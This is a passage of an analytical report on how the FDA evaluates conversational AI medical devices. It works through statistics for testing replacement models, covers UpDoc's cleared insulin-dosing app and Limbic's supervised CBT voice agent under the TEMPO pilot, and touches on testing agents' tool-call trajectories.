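√(0.95 × 0.05/400 + 0.94 × 0.06/400) ≈ 0.0161

or 1.61 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −4.2 to +2.2 points. The new version may be slightly better than the old one, or it may be four points worse. If the agent has 100,000 conversations a year and the test cases are typical of them, a four-point fall means 4,000 more failures a year.

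The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that the two versions are equivalent. A smaller test would be less likely to find a significant difference, so the company could "prove" equivalence by testing less. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. If the plan allows a fall of at most three points, the new version fails because the interval extends to −4.2. With the same pass rates, the company would need about 1,000 cases for each version to rule out a three-point fall.

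Giving both versions the same 400 cases would be more efficient. Suppose the new version fails eight cases that the old one passed and passes four that the old one failed. The pass rates are still 95% and 94%, but only those twelve cases distinguish the versions. The interval shrinks to between −2.7 and +0.7 points, which is narrow enough for the new version to pass. For single messages, the company can make this comparison using saved replies, even if the old model is no longer available. For longer conversations, it has to run both models while both are available. It also has to avoid tuning its prompt to previously used cases, a risk the FDA raises in its questions about reusing test data.

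The overall rate can hide the failures that matter most. If 40 of the 400 cases involve chest pain, the old version might miss none of them and the new version might miss four, with the overall rate still at 94%. So the plan needs a separate, much stricter criterion for chest pain, tested on far more than 40 cases.

Small losses can also add up. If each of four successive replacements were two points worse than the model before it, every one would stay within a three-point margin, but the pass rate would fall from 95% to 87%. The FDA's requirement to compare each version with the original device is meant to catch this, but the company can't run a retired model on new cases. The company could also require every version to reach a fixed minimum, such as 93%, but this only works if the test cases don't get easier over the years.

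### Whether a plan can cover an agent

Without a change control plan, each forced change of model would probably require a new 510(k). The FDA warns that completely rewriting a device's core algorithm may require a new 510(k) even if the maker's claims and the risks stay the same, and replacing the model that writes every reply is at least as large a change. Microsoft retires most models after 18 months, so the maker of an agent could spend much of its time on submissions. A plan also lets the maker and the FDA agree on the pass mark before anyone knows the result, when the maker has no failing product to defend.

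The FDA evidently thinks change control plans can work for some conversational agents, since it authorized one for UpDoc. Its guidance applies to all AI-enabled devices, though the FDA says most of the plans it has reviewed were for machine learning and it tailored many of its recommendations accordingly. It also says more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. A manufacturer can make an agent easier to cover with such a plan by fixing the list of tools, restricting the documents and having a separate program deliver the emergency advice, because a new model then has fewer ways to cause harm.

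The main objection to a change control plan is that its tests, like those under IEC 62304, cover only behavior somebody has thought of. A more capable replacement model might offer to interpret a photo of a rash or work out a child's dose. The plan may have no test for either because the old model never did these things.

The first authorization arguably has the same weakness, because the FDA also relies on a sample of conversations to judge the original agent. A replacement that passes the same tests would then have about as much evidence behind it. I think this argument is mostly right about the tests but not about the people.

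Before the first release, clinicians and FDA reviewers review the product and may ask about something that isn't on any list of checks. Under a change control plan, the maker can rerun the listed checks after a change without anyone repeating that broader review.

The protocol could require that, at each change of model, clinicians who haven't worked on the product spend several days trying to get the agent to go beyond its intended use. A single success would block the release until the company had fixed the fault or gone back to the FDA. The plan would then only have to state clearly what the agent is for, rather than predict what a new model might do. Clinicians would still miss rare failures, for the same reasons that Woebot's reviewers could have, so the company would also have to monitor real conversations and be able to withdraw the new version quickly. With a hosted model, the company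 would therefore have to switch well before the provider retires the old one.

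## UpDoc: a cleared conversational agent around a fixed dose calculator

UpDoc is a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients can report their blood sugar by talking to the app, and its maker, also called UpDoc, says it uses large language models for the conversation. The app calculates the dose using fixed rules and a plan set by the patient's clinician. The FDA cleared the app on December 23, 2025, together with a change control plan.

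The dose calculator is a deterministic core, the part of a product that computes its decision by fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. Testers can check it as thoroughly as a script. But the calculator uses the number it gets from the conversation, so if the software misunderstands the patient, the dose will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

### The parts of the product

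The FDA's six-page *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients, and a cloud application. The cloud application contains a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service".

In the portal, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides how the app should respond to high or low readings and to symptoms. Patients can type, chat or speak to report their readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they have taken. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly.

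Finding the right dose of insulin usually takes many small adjustments, a process called titration. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and a primary care physician, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that patients often wait three months to see a doctor for the next adjustment.

### One adjustment, from reading to dose

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day. Under a simple, made-up plan, the software averages the last three morning blood sugar readings. If the average is between 80 and 130 mg/dL, the dose stays the same. If the average is higher, the dose rises by 10%, and if it is lower, the dose falls by 10%.

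1. On the third morning, the patient tells the app, "It's one fifty-two today."
2. The conversation software turns this into an entry: blood sugar, 152, before breakfast, today.
3. The calculator averages 152 with the two earlier readings, 141 and 145, and gets 146.
4. Because 146 is above 130, it raises the dose from 20 units to 22.
5. It checks that the increase is within the plan's limits.
6. The app tells the patient to take 22 units until the next adjustment.

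The FDA's record supports this outline. Patients can speak to the agent to enter a reading and receive new instructions, which the cloud application computes from the clinician's settings. The record doesn't explain how the software extracts the reading from a patient's sentence, or whether a language model or a fixed template words the reply. It also doesn't state which of the two cloud services computes the dose, though the names suggest the Clinical Service.

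The company's summary, included in the FDA's clearance letter (2025), describes the limits in more detail. One adjustment can change the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. The dose can increase every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, and decrease daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

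### A comparison instead of a clinical study

The company took the 510(k) route and compared UpDoc with d-Nav, a system from Hygieia that also computes a patient's next insulin dose from blood sugar readings. Caffrey (2019) reported the clearance of d-Nav's phone app in *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*. Patients type their readings into d-Nav or send them from a meter. UpDoc adds voice and chat and takes symptoms into account.

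The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the database entry for the product, classifies UpDoc as "Calculator, Drug Dose". The review took 85 days.

The company did no clinical testing for the submission. It relied on software testing under IEC 62304, cybersecurity testing and human-factors studies, in which typical users try to operate a product and observers look for dangerous mistakes. These studies included clinicians and patients with varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes. The FDA concluded that users could perform all the critical tasks safely. Neither public summary gives the number of participants or the number who entered a reading by voice.

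This is reasonable evidence for the calculator. The clinician's plan determines the right answer for any set of readings, so a tester can work it out independently and compare it with the calculator's output. A clinical study would mostly have shown whether frequent adjustments help patients and whether patients follow the instructions. Those questions are important, but they apply to d-Nav too.

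The company's publicity cites a randomized trial that its founders ran at Stanford, in which a voice-based system adjusted patients' insulin. Vakili says that 81% of those patients had their blood sugar under control after two months, against about 25% of those with standard care. He attributes the better results to the voice group having five times as many prescription adjustments. Vakili also says that the trial used a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time", and Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the founders started the company three months after the trial ended. The trial supports adjusting insulin often and by voice, but its results, like those of Tessa's trial, don't automatically apply to a later product with different conversation software.

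### What the company may change

The decision summary announces "six categories" of permitted change but numbers only five, and the company's own summary also counts five:

1. **Default values and clinical definitions**, such as the target range, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can set, and the symptoms that count as signs of low blood sugar.
2. **Insulin products**, including newly approved ones and updated dose ranges.
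3. **Dosing features**, such as carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, which are tables that give a dose for each range of blood sugar.
4. **The interface**, including its layout and new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
5. **Ways of entering data**, such as Apple HealthKit, a new glucose monitor or voice commands.

Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and leave the core clinical decisions as they are. A new version has to pass every automated test. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in converting units. (Some meters report blood sugar in mmol/L, which gives a number 18 times smaller.)

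These conditions protect the calculator much better than they protect its inputs. In carbohydrate counting, for example, a patient who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate needs 1.5 units for a meal with 15 grams. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the calculator returns 5 units, which is correct for the number it received. The dosing logic is as deterministic as before, but the dose now depends on one more number that the software may have to extract from speech.

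The exact-match requirement also suits some inputs better than others. A developer can inspect the code that copies a reading from a glucose monitor and show that it never alters the number, but no test can show that speech recognition never makes a mistake. If the app understood 500 spoken readings without an error, it would meet the 100% pass rate, but by the rule of three its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

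None of the categories in UpDoc's plan covers replacing a language model, so the plan doesn't show that the FDA will let a maker change a conversational agent's model. According to its summary, the company will assess whether each change outside the plan needs a new submission. If the app depends on a hosted model, the company will have to make that assessment when the provider retires the model.

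The deterministic dose calculator should make this question easier to answer. A new language model could change how the app understands patients and words its replies, but not how it calculates a dose. Much of the retesting would therefore check whether the new model extracts the right facts, and an extracted blood sugar reading can be compared with the correct value. The company could have written such a test into its plan.

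### The claim to be first

On June 25, 2026, six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had the first FDA-cleared medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The FDA's public record neither confirms nor contradicts this. It mentions voice, chat and a conversational agent, but never a language model or generative AI, so it would also fit a scripted system with a speech recognizer.

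Two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) told members of Congress that the FDA did "not appear to have authorized" any device with generative AI. UpDoc had by then been in the FDA's records for more than five months. The most likely explanation is that the researchers relied on public records, and UpDoc's record gave them no reason to count it as a generative AI device.

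On the day of the announcement, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, noted in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that it might refer to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published. However, the law firms McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, and Steptoe, in *The Weekly Inference*, connect the announcement to the December clearance. Both attribute the claim to be first to UpDoc.

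If the company is right, the FDA has cleared a device with a patient-facing language model, and the public can't see what evidence the agency required about that model. Other makers can copy the overall design from the record, but they can't copy the tests of the language model, which is the device's least predictable part.

The announcement also describes a broader product than the record does. It mentions arranging lab tests and coordinating with care teams, and Vakili talks about starting and stopping medications. The clearance covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes.

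### What patents and press reports suggest

Sources outside the FDA record describe the language model more specifically. Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The abstract of one UpDoc patent, listed on the website Justia, describes a way of using clinical algorithms to configure a conversational AI model for managing diabetes medication.

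Innolitics infers from such sources that a language model turns the conversation into structured facts, software checks those facts, and a fixed protocol then selects the action. Steptoe also describes a locked dosing algorithm, with a language model handling the conversation. This design is plausible and consistent with the FDA's documents. But a patent doesn't show what a company built, as Innolitics acknowledges, and UpDoc could have replaced its 2024 models before the clearance.

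### A correct calculation with the wrong number

Suppose the same patient, still on 20 units, had readings of 84 two days ago and 180 yesterday. This morning the patient says, "one-eighty, no, that was yesterday, today one-twenty."

The correct average is (84 + 180 + 120)/3 = 128, which is within the target range, so the dose should stay at 20 units. But if the software records 180 for today, the average becomes 148 and the calculator raises the dose to 22. The calculator would still pass every test, because 22 units is the correct dose for the readings it received.

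A language model that set the dose itself might output 200 units, but the calculator can't exceed the clinician's limits. With the default limit, one wrong reading could add at most 4 units to this patient's dose. If the extra insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar too far, later readings should bring the dose back down, provided the software records them correctly.

Missing a low reading would be more dangerous. Suppose the patient says "sixty-two" and the software records 162. For a reading of 62, the plan would probably have the app tell the patient to eat something sweet. Instead, the patient gets no warning and perhaps a higher dose. Missing a symptom carries the same risk. If someone says "I was a bit shaky earlier, but I'm fine now" and the software records no symptoms, the app doesn't lock.

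Innolitics puts the main risk as a question: "Will the model extract and route the right facts?" There are several ways to reduce it.

The simplest safeguard is for the app to confirm the reading by asking, "Your reading this morning was 180. Is that right?" Some patients will say yes without listening, so it would be safer to show the number and date on the screen, or to make the patient type the reading before any dose increase. Suppose 10,000 patients each speak one reading a day and the software gets one in 1,000 wrong. There would be 3,650 wrong readings a year, and 365 would remain if patients caught nine out of ten.

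A range check would reject an impossible reading such as 1,200, but 180 and 162 are both ordinary for someone with diabetes. Comparing the new reading with recent ones wouldn't help in the first example either, because the patient had a reading of 180 the day before.

The company can also measure how often extraction fails by having people label recordings of patients and comparing those labels with what the software recorded. The recordings need to include plenty of difficult cases. If only 2% of patients correct themselves mid-sentence, a random sample of 3,000 recordings contains about 60 such corrections. Even if the software handled all 60 correctly, its error rate on corrections could be as high as 5%.

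| Safeguard | Would it help when 180 replaces 120? | In the public record? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each dose change | Limits the size of the error | Yes |
| Lock after an unlisted symptom | No | Yes |
| Reading sent directly by a meter | Yes, it avoids the error | Yes, as an option |
| Patient confirms the spoken reading | Usually | No |
| Range check on the reading | No | No |
| Measured extraction error | Shows how common such errors are | No |

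The company may well have all the safeguards that the record leaves out. The FDA's reviewers saw far more than the short public summary contains, and the summary mentions comprehensive testing "across anticipated use scenarios". Vakili says physicians are still double-checking the system in its first deployments. They might notice an unusual dose, but a mistaken 180 in the log looks like any other reading.

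Patients also make mistakes with keypads and paper diaries. A d-Nav user can type 180 instead of 120, for example. A fair test would have the same patients enter readings by voice and by keypad, then compare both with the meter's memory. If voice did no worse, the comparison with d-Nav would be much more convincing. The public record contains no error rate for either method.

A number could also change in the app's reply. If a language model words the message, the message might read "thirty-two units" when the calculator returned 22. This is easier to prevent, because ordinary software can insert the dose into a fixed sentence or block any message whose number differs from the calculator's. Neither method appears in the public record.

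The company is already working on a harder case. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, selected UpDoc to build an autonomous agent for heart failure, with the aim of getting FDA authorization. People with heart failure can report their weight as a number, but they describe symptoms such as breathlessness and swollen ankles in words. Two clinicians hearing the same description might record it differently, so the company would first have to decide what counts as an extraction error.

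## Limbic: a generative therapist on the market before authorization

UpDoc can leave its main clinical decision to a calculator because an insulin dose is a number. In talk therapy the conversation is the treatment, so the language model has to generate the treatment itself. Limbic, a London-based company that makes AI for mental health care, began offering a service of this kind, Unpacked, in the United States on August 27, 2026. It provides cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. The FDA hasn't authorized Unpacked, but Limbic offers it through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets selected devices reach patients while their makers collect evidence.

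Unpacked is for people on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees*, patients talk to a voice agent in scheduled 20-minute calls and need only a landline. Licensed clinicians from a medical group that Limbic set up review each patient's progress and sessions, get safety alerts in real time and can take over.

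*Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device ...* (Giese, 2026) says that Unpacked shouldn't be used by people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or an eating disorder, or by frail patients over 80. But suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression, and someone who had none at enrollment may have them a month later, so the software has to monitor every call for them.

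### One message, from the patient to the reply

Limbic surrounds a general-purpose foundation model with a set of smaller programs that it calls a cognitive layer. Some are classifiers, some are fine-tuned versions of the open model Llama 3, and one is a decision tree. Suppose a patient says, "I skipped choir again. What's the point? They only put up with me." Going by Giese's account of the layer, the message would take roughly this path:

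1. A risk detector looks for suicidal thoughts or a danger to others. "What's the point?" could be about choir or about living. If the detector flags the message, the software refers the patient to a human and the foundation model doesn't answer.
2. Two more classifiers look for sensitive topics, such as a trauma that the agent shouldn't probe, and for attempts to manipulate the model or change the subject.
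3. Other models update a list of the patient's problems and infer which of 16 thoughts, feelings and behaviors are present. Here they might record low mood and avoiding friends.
4. The decision tree, which follows a CBT manual, picks a technique, perhaps looking at the evidence for a belief.
5. The software gathers material on that technique and builds a tightly constrained prompt. It might tell the model to ask one question about the belief and not to argue.
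6. The foundation model drafts a reply, such as "What did they do that made you think so?"
7. Output models check the draft for harm, for breaches of medical device rules, and for whether it continues the treatment and is likely to help. If it passes, the patient hears it.

Woebot's generative version had a similar sequence of checks, but most of its clinical rules were in the prompt. Limbic uses a decision tree to choose the technique, so that one clinical choice is predictable and a tester could follow every branch. The tree can still pick the wrong technique if the models that run before it misinterpret what the patient says, and UpDoc's calculator has a similar weakness.

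### Scores for the parts

Each part has a narrow job, so Limbic can test it on a fixed set of labeled examples and reuse the set after changing the part. Giese gives these results from the company's study:

| What the component judges | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the patient's message | 2,626 | F1 = 0.69 |
| Sensitive topics | 284 | F1 = 0.63 |
| Manipulation or an off-topic message | 546 | F1 = 0.84 |
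| The patient's list of problems | 6,457 | F1 = 0.75 |
| Thoughts, feelings and behaviors | 11,371 | F1 = 0.78 |
| Material for the chosen technique | 1,364 | 96% accuracy |
| Harm or rule-breaking in the reply | 1,400 | F1 = 0.73 |
| Whether the reply continues treatment | 26,000 | F1 = 0.59 |
| Whether the reply helps more than average | 3,400 | F1 = 0.61 |

The example counts appear to include some examples that Limbic used to tune the models. Giese would expect an FDA submission to explain how the company chose the examples, who decided the right answers, and what passing score it had set in advance.

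F1 combines two measures. For the risk detector, precision is the share of flagged messages that really show risk, and recall is the share of risky messages that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is close to the lower of the two when they are far apart:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall matters most to a patient in danger, and F1 doesn't reveal it. Suppose 200 of the 2,626 messages showed risk. The two hypothetical detectors below have the same F1, but one misses nine times as many of those 200 messages as the other.

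| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky messages flagged | 190 | 110 |
| Risky messages missed | 10 | 90 |
| Safe messages flagged | 161 | 9 |
| Safe messages passed | 2,265 | 2,417 |
| Precision | 54% | 92% |
| Recall | 95% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the published F1 score is for risky messages alone, the detector's recall could be anywhere from 53% to 100%, so it might miss anywhere from none of them to almost half.

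Detector A looks clearly better than B except for its false alarms. In calls where a patient says 40 harmless things, A would raise at least one false alarm about 94% of the time, compared with about 14% for B. A company could reasonably worry that clinicians would start to ignore A.

Limbic's F1 of 0.61 for judging whether a reply helps more than average is also hard to interpret. If half the test replies helped more than average, a program that always answered "yes" would score higher, with an F1 of 0.67 for "yes" alone. But if Limbic averaged the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no", the same program would score only 0.33. Without knowing which method Limbic used, a reader can't tell whether its model does better than that program.

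### What happens after a missed warning

Limbic's checks, like Woebot's, could all miss the same problem. Suppose a patient says, "I've been giving my things away," and the risk detector doesn't flag it as a possible sign of suicide risk. The foundation model might answer, "That's generous. How did it feel?" That reply is harmless by itself, so an output check that looked only at the reply would pass it.

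The supervising clinician might notice, but would need time to read or listen. If one clinician looked after 200 patients who each had a 20-minute weekly call, listening to every call would take about 67 hours a week. Ross Harper, Limbic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the service can "massively increase the number of patients" the company supports. Clinicians with more patients must rely more on alerts, and a missed message may not trigger one. Limbic could measure this by planting risky messages in test calls and recording how many reach a clinician and how quickly.

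### A blinded comparison with therapists

Scores for the parts don't show whether the whole conversation is good therapy. Limbic tested whole conversations in a randomized study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 as *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues). Each of the 227 participants had a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's layer. The participants had concerns such as low mood or worry, but hadn't reported any risk of harming themselves.

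Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymized transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors also use to judge human therapists. Giese reports a mean of 4.5 for the models with the layer and 3.2 for the bare models. The human therapists scored lower than the models with the layer, though Limbic's summary doesn't include their mean. About three quarters of the AI-led sessions scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the therapists' sessions.

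The scale normally covers eleven skills, each scored from 0 to 6, and trainers often treat a total of 40, or about 3.6 per skill, as competent. If the study's figures are averages per skill, the layer raised the models' scores from just below that threshold to well above it.

This comparison between models with and without the layer is the study's strongest result, because the foundation models were the same and people were randomly assigned to a version. It doesn't show that all of Limbic's components are necessary. Scores on the scale depend on things like setting an agenda and guiding the patient with questions, and a well-written prompt alone might achieve some of that.

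The result against human therapists is weaker. According to a guide for parents by Emora Health, only six therapists took part, and every session was in text. Six therapists are too few to represent the profession, and typing may have put them at a disadvantage, since most therapists are used to talking. Participants' ratings of the AI and the therapists were statistically indistinguishable, so whatever impressed the clinicians apparently mattered less to the participants.

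Unpacked also works by voice, so it has to cope with misheard words, pauses and interruptions that never arise in text. Harper says another Limbic study found that patients formed a better bond with a voice agent than with a text version of the same therapy. That finding doesn't show that the risk detector works as well on speech as on text.

### A language model as the rater

Limbic already had an app in use, so the researchers could also examine 19,674 real conversations with 8,920 people. Most of these people used a well-being app in North America. The other 485 were patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) who used the app alongside therapy with a human.

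Clinicians would need nearly 5,000 hours to read those conversations at 15 minutes each, so the researchers had a language model rate them on the same scale the clinicians used. They checked the model's ratings against the clinicians' ratings from the randomized study, and clinicians also scored another 128 transcripts.

This is a sensible way to track average quality. If a new release makes the agent worse at guiding patients with questions, the ratings should fall within days, and clinicians can then read a sample to find out why. But agreement with clinicians on ordinary sessions doesn't show that the rater detects rare, dangerous replies. Suppose one conversation in 500 contained such a reply. The full set would include about 39 of these conversations, but there is a 77% chance that none would be among the 128 that clinicians scored. In that case, the rater could agree with the clinicians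 on all 128 even if it missed every dangerous reply in the full set.

Clinicians could instead look for the rater's mistakes by writing dangerous replies into copies of real transcripts and counting how many the rater catches, or by reading every conversation that came before a complaint or an emergency.

### Whether patients got better

A skillfully conducted session may not help the patient. The competence scale rates what a therapist does in one transcript, and the randomized study didn't follow people through a course of treatment.

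In the real-world data, 52% of the people with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned people to more or less exposure. The layer is most active during structured therapy and does little during open conversation, so people who did more exercises had more exposure. These people may have been more motivated or less ill, and so might have recovered more often with any treatment.

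A separate randomized trial did measure symptoms. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, gave 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic Care, a generative therapy app, or CBT workbooks as PDF files. Over six weeks, the app group used the app 2.4 times as often as the other group used the workbooks, and for 3.8 times as long. Symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. App users who chose to use its personalized features had larger falls in anxiety, but because they chose to, this comparison has the same weakness as the 52% figure.

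Workbooks are a tougher comparison than the waiting list in Tessa's trial, so matching them is a respectable result. But the app's users spent much more time on therapy than workbook users and didn't improve more overall. The app tested was also a different product from Unpacked and lacked its calls and supervising clinicians.

### Why recorded conversations can't be replayed

As with Woebot's saved messages, Limbic can't test a new version of its software simply by replaying the 19,674 conversations, because the patients were answering the old version. In the choir example, the old version asked what the others had done, and the patient answered, "Nobody saved me a seat." If the new version instead asks, "When did you last enjoy going?", the recorded reply is still "Nobody saved me a seat," which doesn't answer the question. The new version then has to continue a conversation that makes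 no sense, so its later replies are weak evidence of how it would treat a real person.

If the new version's reply would have changed the patient's answer in one turn out of ten, a 20-turn recording has only a 12% chance of staying valid to the end. Running the new version silently alongside the old one during live calls has the same problem, because the patient hears only the old version.

Recordings can still test one step at a time. Limbic can run its risk detector on every saved message, because the detector only has to classify what the patient said. Limbic can also stop a recording at any point and have the new version write the next reply. But the old version's replies shaped the conversation up to that point. If the new version tends to let patients talk themselves into despair over ten turns, each reply may look fine on its own, and the old recordings may contain nothing similar.

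Giese predicts that a major update may require a new study of whole conversations with live participants, which will make interactive devices more expensive to test.

### Four models in the same layer

Limbic's randomized study also addressed the problem that ended Woebot's system, the retirement of a foundation model. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, each with and without the layer. The models differed in quality on their own but scored about the same with the layer.

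This is good evidence that the layer, more than the choice among those four models, determined how competent a session looked. Giese suggests that varying the model in a study like this could help support a predetermined change control plan that covers such replacements. Parts of the layer are built on Llama 3, whose weights are public, so Limbic can keep its copies of Llama 3 even when the company behind the conversational model retires that model.

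But the models could still differ despite their similar averages. Four bare models, four models with the layer and the human therapists make nine conditions. If the researchers had divided the participants evenly, each condition would have had about 25 sessions. If scores varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models would extend about 0.44 points either way, a third of the layer's effect.

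The gap is even bigger for dangerous replies. By the rule of three, 25 sessions without one would still be consistent with a rate of up to 12% of sessions. An untested model may also behave differently from the four in the study. GPT-4 came out in 2023, three years before the results, and a newer model might follow Limbic's prompt more closely or be more willing to offer advice that the prompt didn't ask for.

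The result therefore gives reason to expect a replacement to work, but Limbic would still have to test it. With the same invented standard deviation, it would need about 110 live sessions on each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.3 points if the two are equally good. That is nearly as many people as took part in the original study, and the old model has to stay available until they finish.

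The layer restricts what the foundation model is allowed to do, which makes changing the model less risky but may also prevent patients from benefiting when the new model is better.

### How TEMPO works

The FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025 together with ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments for managing a chronic condition and ties them to measured improvements in patients' health. A maker can join TEMPO only if its device supports clinician-supervised outpatient care and has no potential for serious risk to patients.

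The law still requires authorization, but the FDA tells the company that, under stated conditions, it doesn't intend to enforce that requirement, a practice called enforcement discretion. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the exception applies only to care under ACCESS. If Limbic sold Unpacked for the same purpose outside the program, it would generally need authorization first.

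The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the notice that set up the program, describes what the agency may ask for before choosing a company, including data showing that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help, and a plan for controlling risks. During the pilot, companies collect data on real patients and share it with the FDA. They may also send interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events and new risks. The FDA expects each company to then apply for authorization using that data and any other information it needs. The FDA agrees on the timetable with each company, and joining the pilot doesn't mean that the later application will succeed.

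Harper says Limbic submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for the uses in the pilot. Giese concludes from Limbic's selection that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market, which goes too far if it means evidence that the treatment works.

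The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that it had four in total:

| Company | Product |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring and guidance, mainly for people with or at risk of prediabetes or diabetes |
| Cadence | Software for managing high blood pressure |
| Limbic | Telephone therapy for depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | An app for depression or anxiety, used alongside therapy or medication |

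### The case for and against going first

Supporters of TEMPO can point to Woebot, whose generative version depended on models that were no longer available by the time its trial was published. A system that takes years to authorize may be obsolete by the time it is released. Many people also have no access to a therapist, and some already talk to general-purpose chatbots that have no clinical checks. For them, a supervised service with incomplete evidence may well be safer than what they would otherwise use.

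Real use can also reveal problems that are too rare to show up in a trial. If Unpacked seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, a study of 227 people would have an 11% chance of including anyone harmed, while 10,000 users would include about five.

The main objection is that the discovery would depend on harm to those five people. The FDA also hasn't defined a practical threshold for "serious risk" or specified how much evidence a company needs to join, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*, a law firm's guide for companies. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports critics' complaint that participating companies largely set their own safety boundaries. Limbic's exclusions seem cautious, but they can't remove the risk that an enrolled patient becomes suicidal.

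Even if the FDA chooses not to enforce its own rules on informed consent and ethics boards, care providers in ACCESS must still obtain enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. This includes telling patients that the device is part of the pilot.

A harder problem is determining from the data whether Unpacked causes patients to improve. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would improve anyway. McFadyen and colleagues found similar improvement with the app and with workbooks. If they had studied only the app, all of that improvement would have appeared to come from it. Medicare's risk adjustment of outcomes will help compare providers, but it won't show how the same patients would have done without Unpacked.

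The published rules don't prevent a company from including a comparison group. Limbic could randomly choose which eligible patients start this month and which start in two months, then compare the two groups' symptoms before the second group begins. Patients in immediate need would have to be exempt, and some would dislike the wait. But Limbic would learn from people already joining the program whether its treatment works, and the FDA would have much better evidence when deciding on authorization.

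## Testing and restricting what an agent does with its tools

Limbic's studies evaluated conversations, but some agents also make tool calls, such as ordering a prescription renewal. Unlike bad advice, which does harm only if someone follows it, a bad tool call can send the wrong drug to a pharmacy before anyone has read the agent's output. Testers therefore have to examine what the agent did and whether it would do the same again.

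Developers can also put a small program between the agent and its tools to block forbidden calls. They can prove properties of that program that nobody can prove of the agent.

### Trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of observations, tool calls and results in one task. To renew a blood pressure drug at a patient's request, for example, an agent might read the patient's message, look up their record, receive a list of drugs, query another program about interactions, receive "none found", send the renewal and receive a confirmation. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor error early in a trajectory can cascade into a high-impact action. If the agent opens the record of another patient with the same name, the renewal will go to the wrong person even if the agent carries out every later step correctly.

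An agent with ten tools that makes six calls can choose among a million sequences of tools. The number grows when we also count the arguments, which are the details in each call. If every call names one of 100 patients, there are 10¹⁸ sequences. MedAgentBench, a real test of agents on medical records, offers nine functions and up to eight rounds, according to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). That allows about 43 million sequences of eight calls, before counting arguments.

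Testers have to run the agent repeatedly and look at what it does. They can't search its sequences of tool calls as they would a script's graph, because the model may choose differently next time.

### Average success and success every time

A patient who renews a prescription eight times needs the agent to handle every renewal correctly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the probability that all k runs succeed as pᵏ, if the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p. At 95% per run, all eight renewals would succeed only about 66% of the time.

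Two agents with the same average success rate can differ a lot in how reliably they repeat a task. Suppose an erratic agent has a 95% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task, while a consistent agent always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five. If each task is run eight times, the erratic agent completes about 66% of the tasks without a failure and the consistent agent completes 95%. The consistent agent is also easier to make safe, because its failures appear on the first attempt and the maker can give those five tasks to a person.

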